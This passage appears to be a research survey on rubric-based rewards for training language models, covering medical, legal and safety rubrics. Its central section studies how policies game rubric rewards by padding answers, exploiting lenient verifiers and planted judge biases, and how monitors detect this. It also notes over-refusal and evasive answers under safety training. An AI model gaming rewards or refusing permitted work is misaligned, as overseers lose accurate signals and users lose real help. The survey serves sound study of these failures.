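Many of these experiments use HealthBench, a medical benchmark from OpenAI. It has 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 doctors, according to *Baichuan-M2* (2025), the technical report on a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan. In one conversation, an obstetrics resident describes a pregnant patient with diabetes whose fasting glucose is about 105 mg/dl. American guidelines advise more intensive treatment above 95, and the resident asks whether to raise the insulin dose from 16 units to 20. Besides the dose, a good answer should address the risk of low blood sugar and the need to check on the fetus.

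Each criterion is worth a number of points, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. GPT-4.1 decides which criteria the answer meets. Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, use the same scoring rule as a reward:

$$S = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ met}} p_i}{\sum_{p_i > 0} p_i}, \quad \text{clipped to between 0 and 1}$$

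where $p_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$. An answer gets 1 if it meets every positive criterion and commits no listed fault.

A model's score depends on the judge, so scores from different judges are not comparable. GPT-4.1's verdicts matched those of doctors with a macro F1 of 0.709, where 1 is perfect agreement. Weaker judges gave higher scores. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, Qwen3-32B scored 0.147 with GPT-4.1 as the judge but 0.288 when it judged itself. Averages can also hide dangerous failures. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) notes that performance drops by a third in the worst case and that models were still unreliable in emergencies.

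### Writing criteria from a reference answer

Few datasets come with thousands of criteria written by doctors. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models write the criteria instead. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific prompts, a model read the question and a reference answer, then wrote 7 to 20 criteria and labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a common mistake).

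One science question asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (apparently emulsifiers) affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence stating that it dissolves better in ethanol. The model turned this into seven criteria:

| Criterion | Label | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| States that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol | Essential | 1.0 |
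| Contrasts polar ethanol with non-polar benzene | Essential | 1.0 |
| Discusses the role of solubility constants | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains what "immulcifiers" do | Important | 0.7 |
| Analyses the chemical properties involved | Important | 0.7 |
| Avoids treating boric acid as an ionic compound | Pitfall | 0.9 |
| Adds further detail | Optional | 0.3 |

Only the first criterion comes from the reference answer. The model added the rest from the question and its own knowledge, and it copied the misspelling.

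Gunjal and colleagues tried two ways of combining the criteria. In explicit aggregation, the judge checks each criterion separately, and the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight. An answer that gets the solubility the wrong way round but meets every other criterion would score 4.3 out of 5.3, or 0.81. According to the instructions for writing rubrics, an answer that misses an essential point is invalid, but a weighted sum can still give it a high reward. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole list and gives one rating from 1 to 10. The judge can then treat a wrong conclusion as decisive, but nobody can trace the rating back to particular criteria. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall.

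### One answer, two scores

HealthBench subtracts points for faults, while explicit aggregation gives credit for avoiding them. Suppose a rubric gives 5 points for recommending urgent care and 3 for asking when the symptoms began, and subtracts 2 for naming a diagnosis without evidence. An answer that recommends urgent care, doesn't ask when the symptoms began and names an unsupported diagnosis scores (5 − 2)/(5 + 3) = 0.375 under HealthBench's formula. Explicit aggregation rewrites the fault as a positive criterion worth 2 points, "avoids naming a diagnosis without evidence", so the same answer earns 5 of 10 points, or 0.5.

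| Answer | HealthBench formula | Normalised formula |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care and question, no fault | 1.000 | 1.0 |
| Urgent care and question, with the fault | 0.750 | 0.8 |
| Urgent care only, no fault | 0.625 | 0.7 |
| Urgent care only, with the fault | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Empty answer | 0 | 0.2 |
| Only the fault | 0 (clipped from −0.25) | 0 |

If $x$ is an answer's points after subtracting faults, $P$ the total of the positive points and $N$ the total for faults, the first formula is $x/P$ before clipping and the second is $(x+N)/(P+N)$. These differ only in scale and offset, which GRPO's normalisation cancels, so both formulas produce exactly the same advantages when no score is clipped.

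Clipping matters when the policy is weak. It makes HealthBench's formula give an empty answer and a harmful one the same score, so a group containing only such answers provides no training signal for avoiding harm. The normalised formula ranks the empty answer higher, which discourages faults but can also make saying very little the safest choice on hard prompts. Without division by the standard deviation, HealthBench's formula also produces updates 25% larger than the normalised formula's in this example.

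In both formulas, merits can offset faults. Asking the question adds more to the score than the unsupported diagnosis subtracts, so an answer that does both scores higher than one that does neither. A designer who considers a fault unacceptable has to give it a very large weight or make it a veto.

Judges and rubric writers also mishandle negative criteria. The Baichuan team found that when a judge was asked whether an answer conformed to a negative criterion, it often assessed whether the answer was good instead of whether the fault was present. They fixed this by using a separate prompt for negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues state that they word their pitfall criteria positively, but one of their printed examples describes the omission itself ("Does not mention the risks"). If the formula gave credit for matching that wording, the policy would earn points for leaving the risks out.

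### What the rubrics added

To compare rewards, Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the information it was given varied.

| Information given to the judge | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| None beyond the prompt and answer | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0 |
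| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9 |
| Doctors' own rubric | 34.8 |

Writing the rubric without a reference answer lowered the score by 3.9 points. That rubric was only 0.3 points better than showing the judge the reference answer, although the paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better. The size of the drop also depends on which model writes the rubric. In a further test without reference answers, GPT-4o's rubrics led to a score of 34.2%, and a 7-billion-parameter model's rubrics led to 31.9%.

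Model-written rubrics did about as well as those written by doctors, but the reference answers already reflected doctors' judgement, so this result does not show that expertise is unnecessary.

The importance labels made little difference. Removing them raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make, so the pitfalls they write seldom match the mistakes it makes.

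GPT-4o-mini judged responses during training and also graded the main comparison on HealthBench, so some of the gain may reflect that model's scoring biases. The science results don't have this problem because they come from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. Rubrics improved accuracy on it by up to 7% relative to a plain rating, much less than the 31% gain on HealthBench.

Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on the doctors' rubrics for the 4,000 HealthBench conversations outside the Hard subset. Its score on HealthBench Hard rose from 0.147 to 0.446, and to 0.500 when the policy graded its own answers during training. GPT-5 scored 0.462. Training on the doctors' ideal answers as examples to imitate reduced the score almost to zero. Most of the improvement from rubrics was in completeness and awareness of context, while communication got worse as answers grew longer. The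 training and test criteria came from the same project, so the policy may partly have learned what these doctors tend to ask for.

### Baichuan-M2 and its simulated patients

A fixed rubric suits a single reply, but a doctor usually has to ask questions before giving advice. The Baichuan team therefore trained their 32-billion-parameter model in conversation with a patient simulator. Each simulated patient combines a de-identified medical record with a personality and social background. For example, a patient with little money may resist an expensive treatment, and an introverted one may volunteer less information.

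The simulator has three parts. One writes replies in character, one checks them against the record so that the patient neither invents symptoms nor reveals too much, and one decides when the conversation should end. Without such checks, simulated patients gave away information that the policy was supposed to ask for.

Since no one can write a rubric for a conversation that has not happened yet, a second model writes criteria as the conversation develops. To train it, medical experts chose the dimensions to assess, selected criteria from a model's suggestions and gave each a weight from −10 to 10. Other models then expanded this set. On 100 test cases, the generator's criteria agreed with the experts' 92.7% of the time. This is a loose standard, because GPT-4.1 counted two criteria as consistent if they assessed the same dimension, even if they required different things.

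After supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning had three stages:

1. The policy answered mathematical, medical and other questions with definite answers, which rules could check.
2. It answered open-ended medical questions, and a judge scored the answers against generated rubrics.
3. It talked to simulated patients. The generator read part of each conversation and wrote criteria for the policy's next reply.

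In the second stage, the policy tended to cover everything, which made answers long. The team added a bonus of $4/\sqrt{L}$ for an answer of $L$ tokens, so the bonus was 0.2 at 400 tokens and 0.1 at 1,600. An answer could get the bonus only if its group was already scoring well and it compared well with the others in the group. On a sample of HealthBench, answers became shorter while scores kept rising.

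The finished model, Baichuan-M2, scored 34.7 on HealthBench Hard, behind GPT-5 at 46.2 but ahead of every other model the team compared. But HealthBench grades one reply to a fixed conversation, so it does not test how well the model questions a patient, which was the purpose of the simulator. Medical experts also compared the model with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on 57 complex cases from Chinese hospitals. They preferred Baichuan-M2 most clearly for communication (67% of evaluations) and least clearly for safety (34%), where it was only slightly ahead.

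### Criteria that several models agree on

If a generated criterion is wrong, the judge applies the same mistake to every answer. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by having GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a prompt. A fourth model grouped criteria with the same meaning and kept only those that all three models had proposed.

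Two medical experts rated 136 of these criteria, from 17 questions, and 136 from single generators, without knowing which were which. Each expert judged 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant. For the single-generator criteria, the figures were 86.8% and 86.0%. Nearly all the criteria in both sets were medically valid, so consensus mainly helped by removing valid but clinically irrelevant ones.

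Zhu and colleagues also replaced yes-or-no scoring, which treats omissions and errors as the same failure. Their judge gave 1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, then averaged over the criteria. An answer with two correct points and one error still ties with an answer that has one correct point and two omissions, since both average 1/3. When all eight answers in a group tied, a second judge compared them in pairs to restore some training signal.

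The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter policy. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

| Training | HealthBench Hard | Mean of five other medical tests | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3 | 53.9 | 87.3 |
| Best single generator | 26.0 | 53.5 | 82.3 |
| Consensus criteria | 32.7 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| With penalties for errors | 36.4 | 54.5 | 44.4 |
| With paired comparisons for ties | 39.0 | 54.3 | 74.7 |

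Consensus improved the policy's rubric score but hardly changed its results on the other medical tests. The policy slightly outscored GPT-5 Mini on HealthBench Hard (39.0 to 37.7), but it scored 17.0% on MedXpertQA, a difficult test of medical knowledge, where GPT-5 Mini scored 45.1%. Rubric training seems to have improved the policy's grasp of what a good medical answer should contain much more than its medical knowledge.

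The recovery on IFEval is also hard to attribute to the paired comparisons. They affected only 90 of about 15,500 groups, and each setting had a single training run, so much of the 30-point jump may be due to chance.

### Criteria from observed mistakes

Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, built rubrics from actual failures, whereas Gunjal's pitfalls were guesses about what might go wrong. A model read incorrect solutions alongside the right answers. For each error, it wrote a description, a way to recognise it, and a keyword for the kind of problem where it occurs. The rubrics in the first experiment listed about 250 errors each for fields including software, mathematics and chemical engineering. To check a new solution, a judge picks the relevant keywords, then looks only for the errors filed under them.

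Any match fails the whole solution, so good points cannot offset an error. This made the judge better at spotting wrong solutions in all three fields, but also made it reject more correct ones.

The rubric used in training came from 200 incorrect solutions. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with it scored 15.2% on mathematics problems, compared with 10.5% with a plain judge and 16.1% with answer checking. The lead over the plain judge is about 16 problems out of 340, and the figures come from each run's best checkpoint. The result is promising for fields such as engineering, where experts can explain a few hundred failures but cannot supply an answer to every training question.

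### Taking criteria in turn

When rubric scores are combined into a single total, an accurate but incomplete answer and a complete but inaccurate one may both score 0.5, and GRPO learns nothing from the difference between them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoided the total by sorting HealthBench's criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality, and rewarding only one class at a time.

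They also proved that averaging reduces the variance of the reward. If the classes have equal variance $\sigma^2$, relative weights $\beta_m$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the total is

$$\sigma^2 \Big( \rho + (1-\rho) \sum_m \beta_m^2 \Big)$$

If five equally weighted classes each have variance $\sigma^2$ and a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of their weighted total is 60% of $\sigma^2$. The measured variances were 0.10 for the total and 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes.

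| Policy | Weighted total | One class at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The gains are small but consistent, and each score is an average over five runs. Avoiding the loss of signal when criteria conflict seems to explain the gains better than lower variance does. Lower variance is probably not the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would cancel a uniform reduction. The order of the classes also affected the results, so alternating between them requires choosing a schedule instead of weights.

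### Legal rubrics

In law, as in medicine, a correct conclusion may rest on the wrong grounds. In *LexReward*, Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) worked with legal experts to divide the quality of Chinese legal answers into three dimensions: style (terminology and sentence structure), elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and chain (the order and soundness of the reasoning). Rules and LLM judges scored answers from several models on each dimension. The team then trained Bradley–Terry reward models on the resulting preferences, partly because rubric scores often tied.

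With GRPO, each reward model improved the policy on its own dimension, and the reward models worked better than rewarding only correct outcomes. However, a general-purpose reward model did better than the team's specialised model at selecting answers with the right legal elements, averaging 68.0% compared with 66.3%.

*LegalEvolver* (2026) used rubrics more narrowly, to reward a policy's searches of legal databases while it predicted court judgments. Removing the rubric rewards lowered its scores by 1.2 to 1.9 points.

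The evidence from finance is weaker. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, turned experts' assessments of about 100 rewritten search queries into a four-part rubric at the investment company Vanguard. Retrieval improved by up to 6%, but they trained the policy on general-knowledge questions, so we can infer little about financial judgement from the result.

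### Whose standards

People choose a rubric's criteria and weights, so it is less objective than its yes-or-no verdicts suggest. HealthBench mostly encodes the views of its 262 doctors, who worked in 60 countries. They do not always agree, even about whether an answer meets a given criterion. Ye and colleagues' trained model matched doctors' verdicts better than the average doctor did in two areas, global health and responding under uncertainty. Local conditions and attitudes to caution probably differ most in these areas.

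National standards differ too. The insulin question relies on an American guideline, while the Baichuan team say their model did well with Chinese experts partly because it fits Chinese guidelines more closely. Those experts were judging cases with no agreed correct answer. In law, the style score in *LexReward* measures how closely an answer resembles real court documents, a style that may suit a judge better than a client who wants a plain explanation.

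Automatic methods settle such disagreements without showing them. Requiring three models to agree removes any criterion that only one of them noticed, and Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the removed criteria are useful. The models may also make the same mistake. *Autodata* (2026), a system in which models write legal questions and rubrics for training, selects questions partly by how widely the policy's scores vary, to avoid ties. This favours criteria the policy sometimes meets, whether or not a lawyer would consider them the most important. Its instructions do flag criteria that demand a particular precedent when a similar case would do.

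Adding criteria to a rubric doesn't remove the need to choose which ones to include. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a proof that any fixed, finite set of criteria completely fails to capture some true measure of quality.

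## How rubric rewards are gamed

A policy can raise its rubric score without writing better answers, either by writing answers that the judge wrongly credits or by meeting the criteria while getting worse in ways that no criterion covers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) measured the two separately and found both. A better judge greatly reduced the first problem but did not solve the second.

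### A weak verifier, a strong verifier and a panel

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically written rubrics. In each field, one run used a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The four runs otherwise used the same settings.

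For evaluation only, a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the strong verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak verifier agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science, where most of its errors were marking unmet criteria as met.

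The panel is not clearly a better judge than the strong verifier. Measured against about 3,200 human expert verdicts per field, the panel's members reached a macro F1 of 0.79 to 0.81, the strong verifier 0.80 and the weak one about 0.75. The panel's main advantage is that the policy never trained against it and so could not adapt to its particular mistakes.

### The exploitation rate

A simple count of the verifier's mistakes would include errors on answers that the policy could already write before training. Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to know what training was adding, so they compared checkpoints 25 steps apart and looked only at criteria that the verifier had newly begun to credit:

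$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

If the verifier starts crediting five equally weighted criteria and every model on the panel rejects two of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. The measure is conservative because a credit doesn't count as exploitation if even one panel model accepts it.

| Run | Exploitation rate |
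|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak verifier | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | Between 15% and 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, strong verifier | Between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak verifier, about two in three new credits were undeserved. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, wrote better answers overall, but their share of undeserved new credits also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

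HealthBench, whose conversations and criteria played no part in this training, showed the same split. The table gives scores on 1,000 of its conversations.

| Training step | Weak verifier (%) | Strong verifier (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4 | 21.4 |
| 100 | 25.5 | 26.6 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 30.3 |
| 350 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| 450 | 27.7 | 31.6 |

With the weak verifier, the score peaked at step 200 and then lost about a fifth of its gain. (The paper reports 25%, but its scores give 19%.) Exploitation wasted the second half of training, but the policy still finished well above the untrained model.

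*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with Qwen3-8B and a different reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. This supports the earlier result, a drop of 1.5 points in a single run, which would be weak evidence on its own. On HealthBench Hard, the reference judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share a company (Scale AI), a training judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a source of rubrics.

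### Three mistakes that verifiers make

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undeserved credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the verifier and the panel and described in one sentence why the verifier was wrong. The descriptions fell into three groups. The medical examples in the table are invented.

| Mistake | Share of cases | Criterion | Answer that gets credit |
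|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Advises stopping ibuprofen and testing kidney function | "Stop taking ibuprofen for now." |
| Credits content that the answer never states | 34.6% | Says to go to hospital because the rash may mean meningitis | "Go to hospital straight away." |
| Accepts a loose match in topic | 29.4% | States that adults should take at most 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours | "Be careful not to take too much paracetamol." |

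The grading prompt told the verifier to require every part of a criterion, so unclear instructions do not explain the first mistake. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each type was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. As training went on, the policy produced more answers of the kinds that the verifiers already misjudged, rather than new kinds.

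Each of the three answers above is reasonable but limited, and a filter for fake answers would pass them all. This makes rubric hacking harder to notice than the empty openers and lone symbols that answer checkers wrongly accept.

### When the verifier is right and the rubric is incomplete

The second failure appears most clearly in the medical run with the strong verifier. The three panel models compared the final policy's answers with the original model's on 500 prompts. When they graded with the rubric, they preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged without it, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. Without the rubric, they also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

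| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

All four runs showed this pattern, and a stronger verifier made it milder. GPT-5.4's ratings of overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one, and by 1.65 and 0.31 in science. Even in the mildest case, science with the strong verifier, the trained policy won only 37.6% of comparisons judged without the rubric.

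The likely reason is that rubrics mostly reward what an answer includes. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer could be wrong or bloated.

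Yang, Guo and colleagues give an example from RubricHub in which the rubric rewards padding. The question is what age range is typical for children with nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation, and one sentence would answer it. The rubric has 16 criteria. One requires each of two synonyms for the condition to appear at least twice, another requires a section titled "Upper Age Limit", and a third requires a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors. Two criteria reward a brief, focused answer, but a policy that ignores them can still earn credit for the other 14.

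Training changed the policy's answers as expected from these weights. The share of inclusion criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, with the largest increase for safety disclaimers (25.6% to 60.4%), while the share of criteria met for correctness and restraint fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. When the policy met more inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its answer also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were false showed no such correlation, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims overall.

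All of this evidence is correlational. One could test causation by training the same policy on rubrics with a different balance, which Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work.

The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench conversations, which suggests some caution about its size. Leaving out ties, judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 57% of prompts, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. The paper links the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, of which 22.5% by weight reward correctness or restraint. Those criteria cannot explain the smaller fall in ratings given without a rubric, because the judges never saw them and the policy had not trained on them. A more likely reason is that the policy's answers lengthened less on these conversations, by a factor of 1.7 instead of 2.8.

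The judges without a rubric still had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it penalizes the kind of answer that training had produced. No doctors compared the two sets of answers, so the 78.4% shows that the rubric conflicts with another reasonable standard, but it doesn't measure how often a doctor would prefer the original model.

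### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Running a panel of three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy's own probabilities. The policy sees a prompt together with its rubric and writes ten answers. It then calculates how probable each of those answers would be with the rubric in view and without it:

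$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big(\ell_{\text{without rubric}} - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}\big)$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If the average is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.3 without it, the gap is −0.4. A gap of zero would mean that the policy writes as if it could see the rubric even when it can't.

The answers written with the rubric in view are hard to match. In medicine, the panel scored them at 0.75 even before training. Without seeing the rubric, the policy trained with the weak verifier never scored above 0.38, about half as much. The answers written with the rubric score so high partly because many criteria state the fact that an answer needs.

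In every run, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak verifier's own reward kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so it was not useful for deciding when to stop. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, stopping when the gap was closest to zero lost at most 0.13% of the panel's peak reward across three policy sizes, while choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap therefore worked as a stopping signal, though in these runs its benefit was mostly saved computation.

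The gap also cannot reveal an incomplete rubric. It measures how far the policy has absorbed the rubric's criteria, so it can narrow even when the policy satisfies them by padding its answers. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept narrowing until the final checkpoint, even though the judges without a rubric rated the resulting answers worse.

### Planting biases in a judge

When a judge's biases arise naturally, nobody knows exactly when hacking begins or which bias caused it. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by adding one known bias at a time. A Qwen3.5-27B judge scored each answer against the rubric, and a second judge added 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The policy, Qwen3-4B, trained on the total, while the researchers tracked the first judge's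 score separately.

They dated the start of hacking to the first step when the bonus had raised the average reward by about 0.1 and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers. They also calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio above 1 means the feature was more common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Rewarded feature | Instruction following: start (odds ratio) | HealthBench: start (odds ratio) |
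|---|---|---|
| Particular words or phrases | Step 116 (1.09) | Step 91 (0.91) |
| Well-wishing tone | Not exploited | Step 68 (1.02) |
| Three-part format | Step 301 (0.86) | Not exploited |
| Self-praise | Step 478 (0.53) | Step 460 (0.57) |

The policy found a bias sooner when the rewarded feature tended to appear in good answers. A friendly closing line spreads along with the helpful answers that contain it, whereas self-praise spreads more slowly because it starts out mostly in poor answers. The researchers suspect that the two unexploited features were too rare for the policy to discover in time, as a low exposure score would also predict. The evidence comes from only six runs with one small policy, but the order in which the policy found the biases stayed the same when the researchers varied the size of the bonus.

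The biases discovered later were no less damaging. Training with the unbiased judge raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. Training with a judge biased toward self-praise lowered it to 36.1, and with the other two exploited biases it ended at 43.2 and 44.4.

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested whether a monitor could find when hacking began from the training log alone. Their detection agent had access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compared early answers with late ones, hypothesized what had changed, and measured how common the change was at different steps to narrow down when it began. It flagged all six hacked runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. General-purpose coding agents given the same logs also flagged all six, but their average errors were 33 to 70 steps.

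Simpler monitors, which judged sampled checkpoints one at a time, missed the gaming in all three HealthBench runs, even when they could see the scores. An invitation to "feel free" to ask more looks harmless in any single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in most answers.

The agent was better at finding when hacking started than at explaining it. In the run that rewarded a well-wishing tone, one version attributed the hacking to padding with commentary and another attributed it to length. The comparison included only runs with hacking, so it does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

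### Which remedies have been tried in training

The evidence is clearest for **stronger verifiers**. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the strong verifier kept the exploitation rate low and at least halved the loss of overall quality. But it could not fix flaws in the rubric, a limit Gupta and Joshi also point out. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses programs to check criteria wherever possible and shows the judge only the context it needs for each criterion, but it has the same limit.

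**Negative criteria** address the omissions, but the evidence that they work is weaker. Gunjal's policies did equally well without the pitfall criteria, which a model had guessed in advance. According to Chen and colleagues, the system in *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a policy to write research reports, instead keeps adding negative rules for hacks that it detects during training. But when criteria are combined in a weighted sum, a policy can still offset these penalties by adding more content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the weighted sum itself, starting from the reversal that Mahmoud's team found.

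Where questions have known answers, a stricter rule is to give the rubric reward only when the final answer is correct. *LongTraceRL* (2026) used this rule to train a policy to answer questions about long documents. When the researchers gave the rubric reward for every answer instead, the total reward was higher but the average test score fell from 59.0 to 57.1, because the policy increasingly listed names from the document. This is good evidence from an actual training run, but the rule can't be applied to most medical advice, which has no final answer to check.

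**Updating the rubric during training** has produced better policies than keeping it fixed. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) compared answers from the current policy with those from a reference policy and turned the differences into new criteria, which improved results by up to 8% over fixed rubrics on several benchmarks. *RARE* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by training two branches from the same checkpoint, one with the old rubric and one with a revised version. The revised rubric led to higher scores for all three styles of video production tested. But each branch ran for only 20 steps, and the declines described above took hundreds.

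Neither result shows that updating rubrics prevents hacking. According to *EvoRubrics* (2026), the criteria in Rezaei's method accumulate in a pool. If most of the new criteria also ask for more content, updating could preserve the imbalance that seems to have caused the hacking.

**Attacking the rubric before training** is an alternative that needs fewer resources. In *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, such as one that names Paris as the capital of France but places France in Asia. Another model then revises the rubric to catch the error, and the cycle repeats up to seven times. The number of criteria hardly grows. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures, including every one that adjusted for length or style. The gains varied widely. On length-adjusted AlpacaEval, repairing the rubrics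 raised the score of a 3-billion-parameter policy from 18.2% to 24.3%, but raised that of a stronger 4-billion-parameter policy only from 41.7% to 42.4%. The study did not track a reference score during training, so its evidence about hacking is indirect.

**Hiding part of the rubric** is the most directly tested remedy. At each training step, Yang, Guo and colleagues randomly removed 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward, the same ones for every answer in a group. A trick that satisfies one generic criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. The table shows the reference judge's scores for Qwen3-8B.

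| Training reward | Medicine: peak | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: peak | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| 30% removed | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| 50% removed | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the peaks barely changed. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a better policy than dropout gave on average later in training. Removing 60% of the criteria in medicine was worse than removing none, and so was giving extra weight to the criteria on which answers differed most (27.0).

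Almost all of these figures, like those in Mahmoud's study, come from one run per setting and from reference judges that are themselves language models. Yang, Guo and colleagues repeated only one setting, in which they removed half the criteria for the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine. The first run appeared to raise the late average from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same settings scored 23.1, so a gain of that size in a single run may not be real.

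## Rewarding safety rules and character

A safety rule such as "do not help anyone cause serious harm" has to cover every prompt, unlike a medical rubric, which covers only one. To turn such a rule into a reward, designers must decide what breaks it, who judges, and how much to reward a safe but useless refusal. If the reward for refusing is too high, the policy learns to over-refuse, or decline harmless requests.

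### From principles to true-or-false statements

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a model's. The team wrote 16 principles. The policy first criticised and rewrote its own harmful answers, then learned to imitate the rewrites. A feedback model then compared two answers to each of about 183,000 prompts, using a randomly chosen principle, such as choosing the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The team trained a reward model on these comparisons and about 135,000 human judgements of helpfulness, then used its scores to train the policy.

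Training for too long made the policy harsh, or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers. An older model trained on human judgements often replied only "I can't answer that", probably because the annotators had been told to choose the more harmless answer, and an evasive answer is completely harmless. For the new tests, the team told annotators to prefer thoughtful answers to evasive ones.

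Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, argued that general principles leave the judging model too much discretion. Their method at OpenAI breaks a policy into propositions, which are simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request". A grader model estimates the probability that each one is true. The propositions also define five classes of answer, from ideal to disallowed. The total reward is

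$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i \phi_i$$

where $R_{\text{helpful}}$ comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness, $\phi_i$ is the probability of a proposition or class, and $w_i$ is its weight.

### Scoring a borderline request

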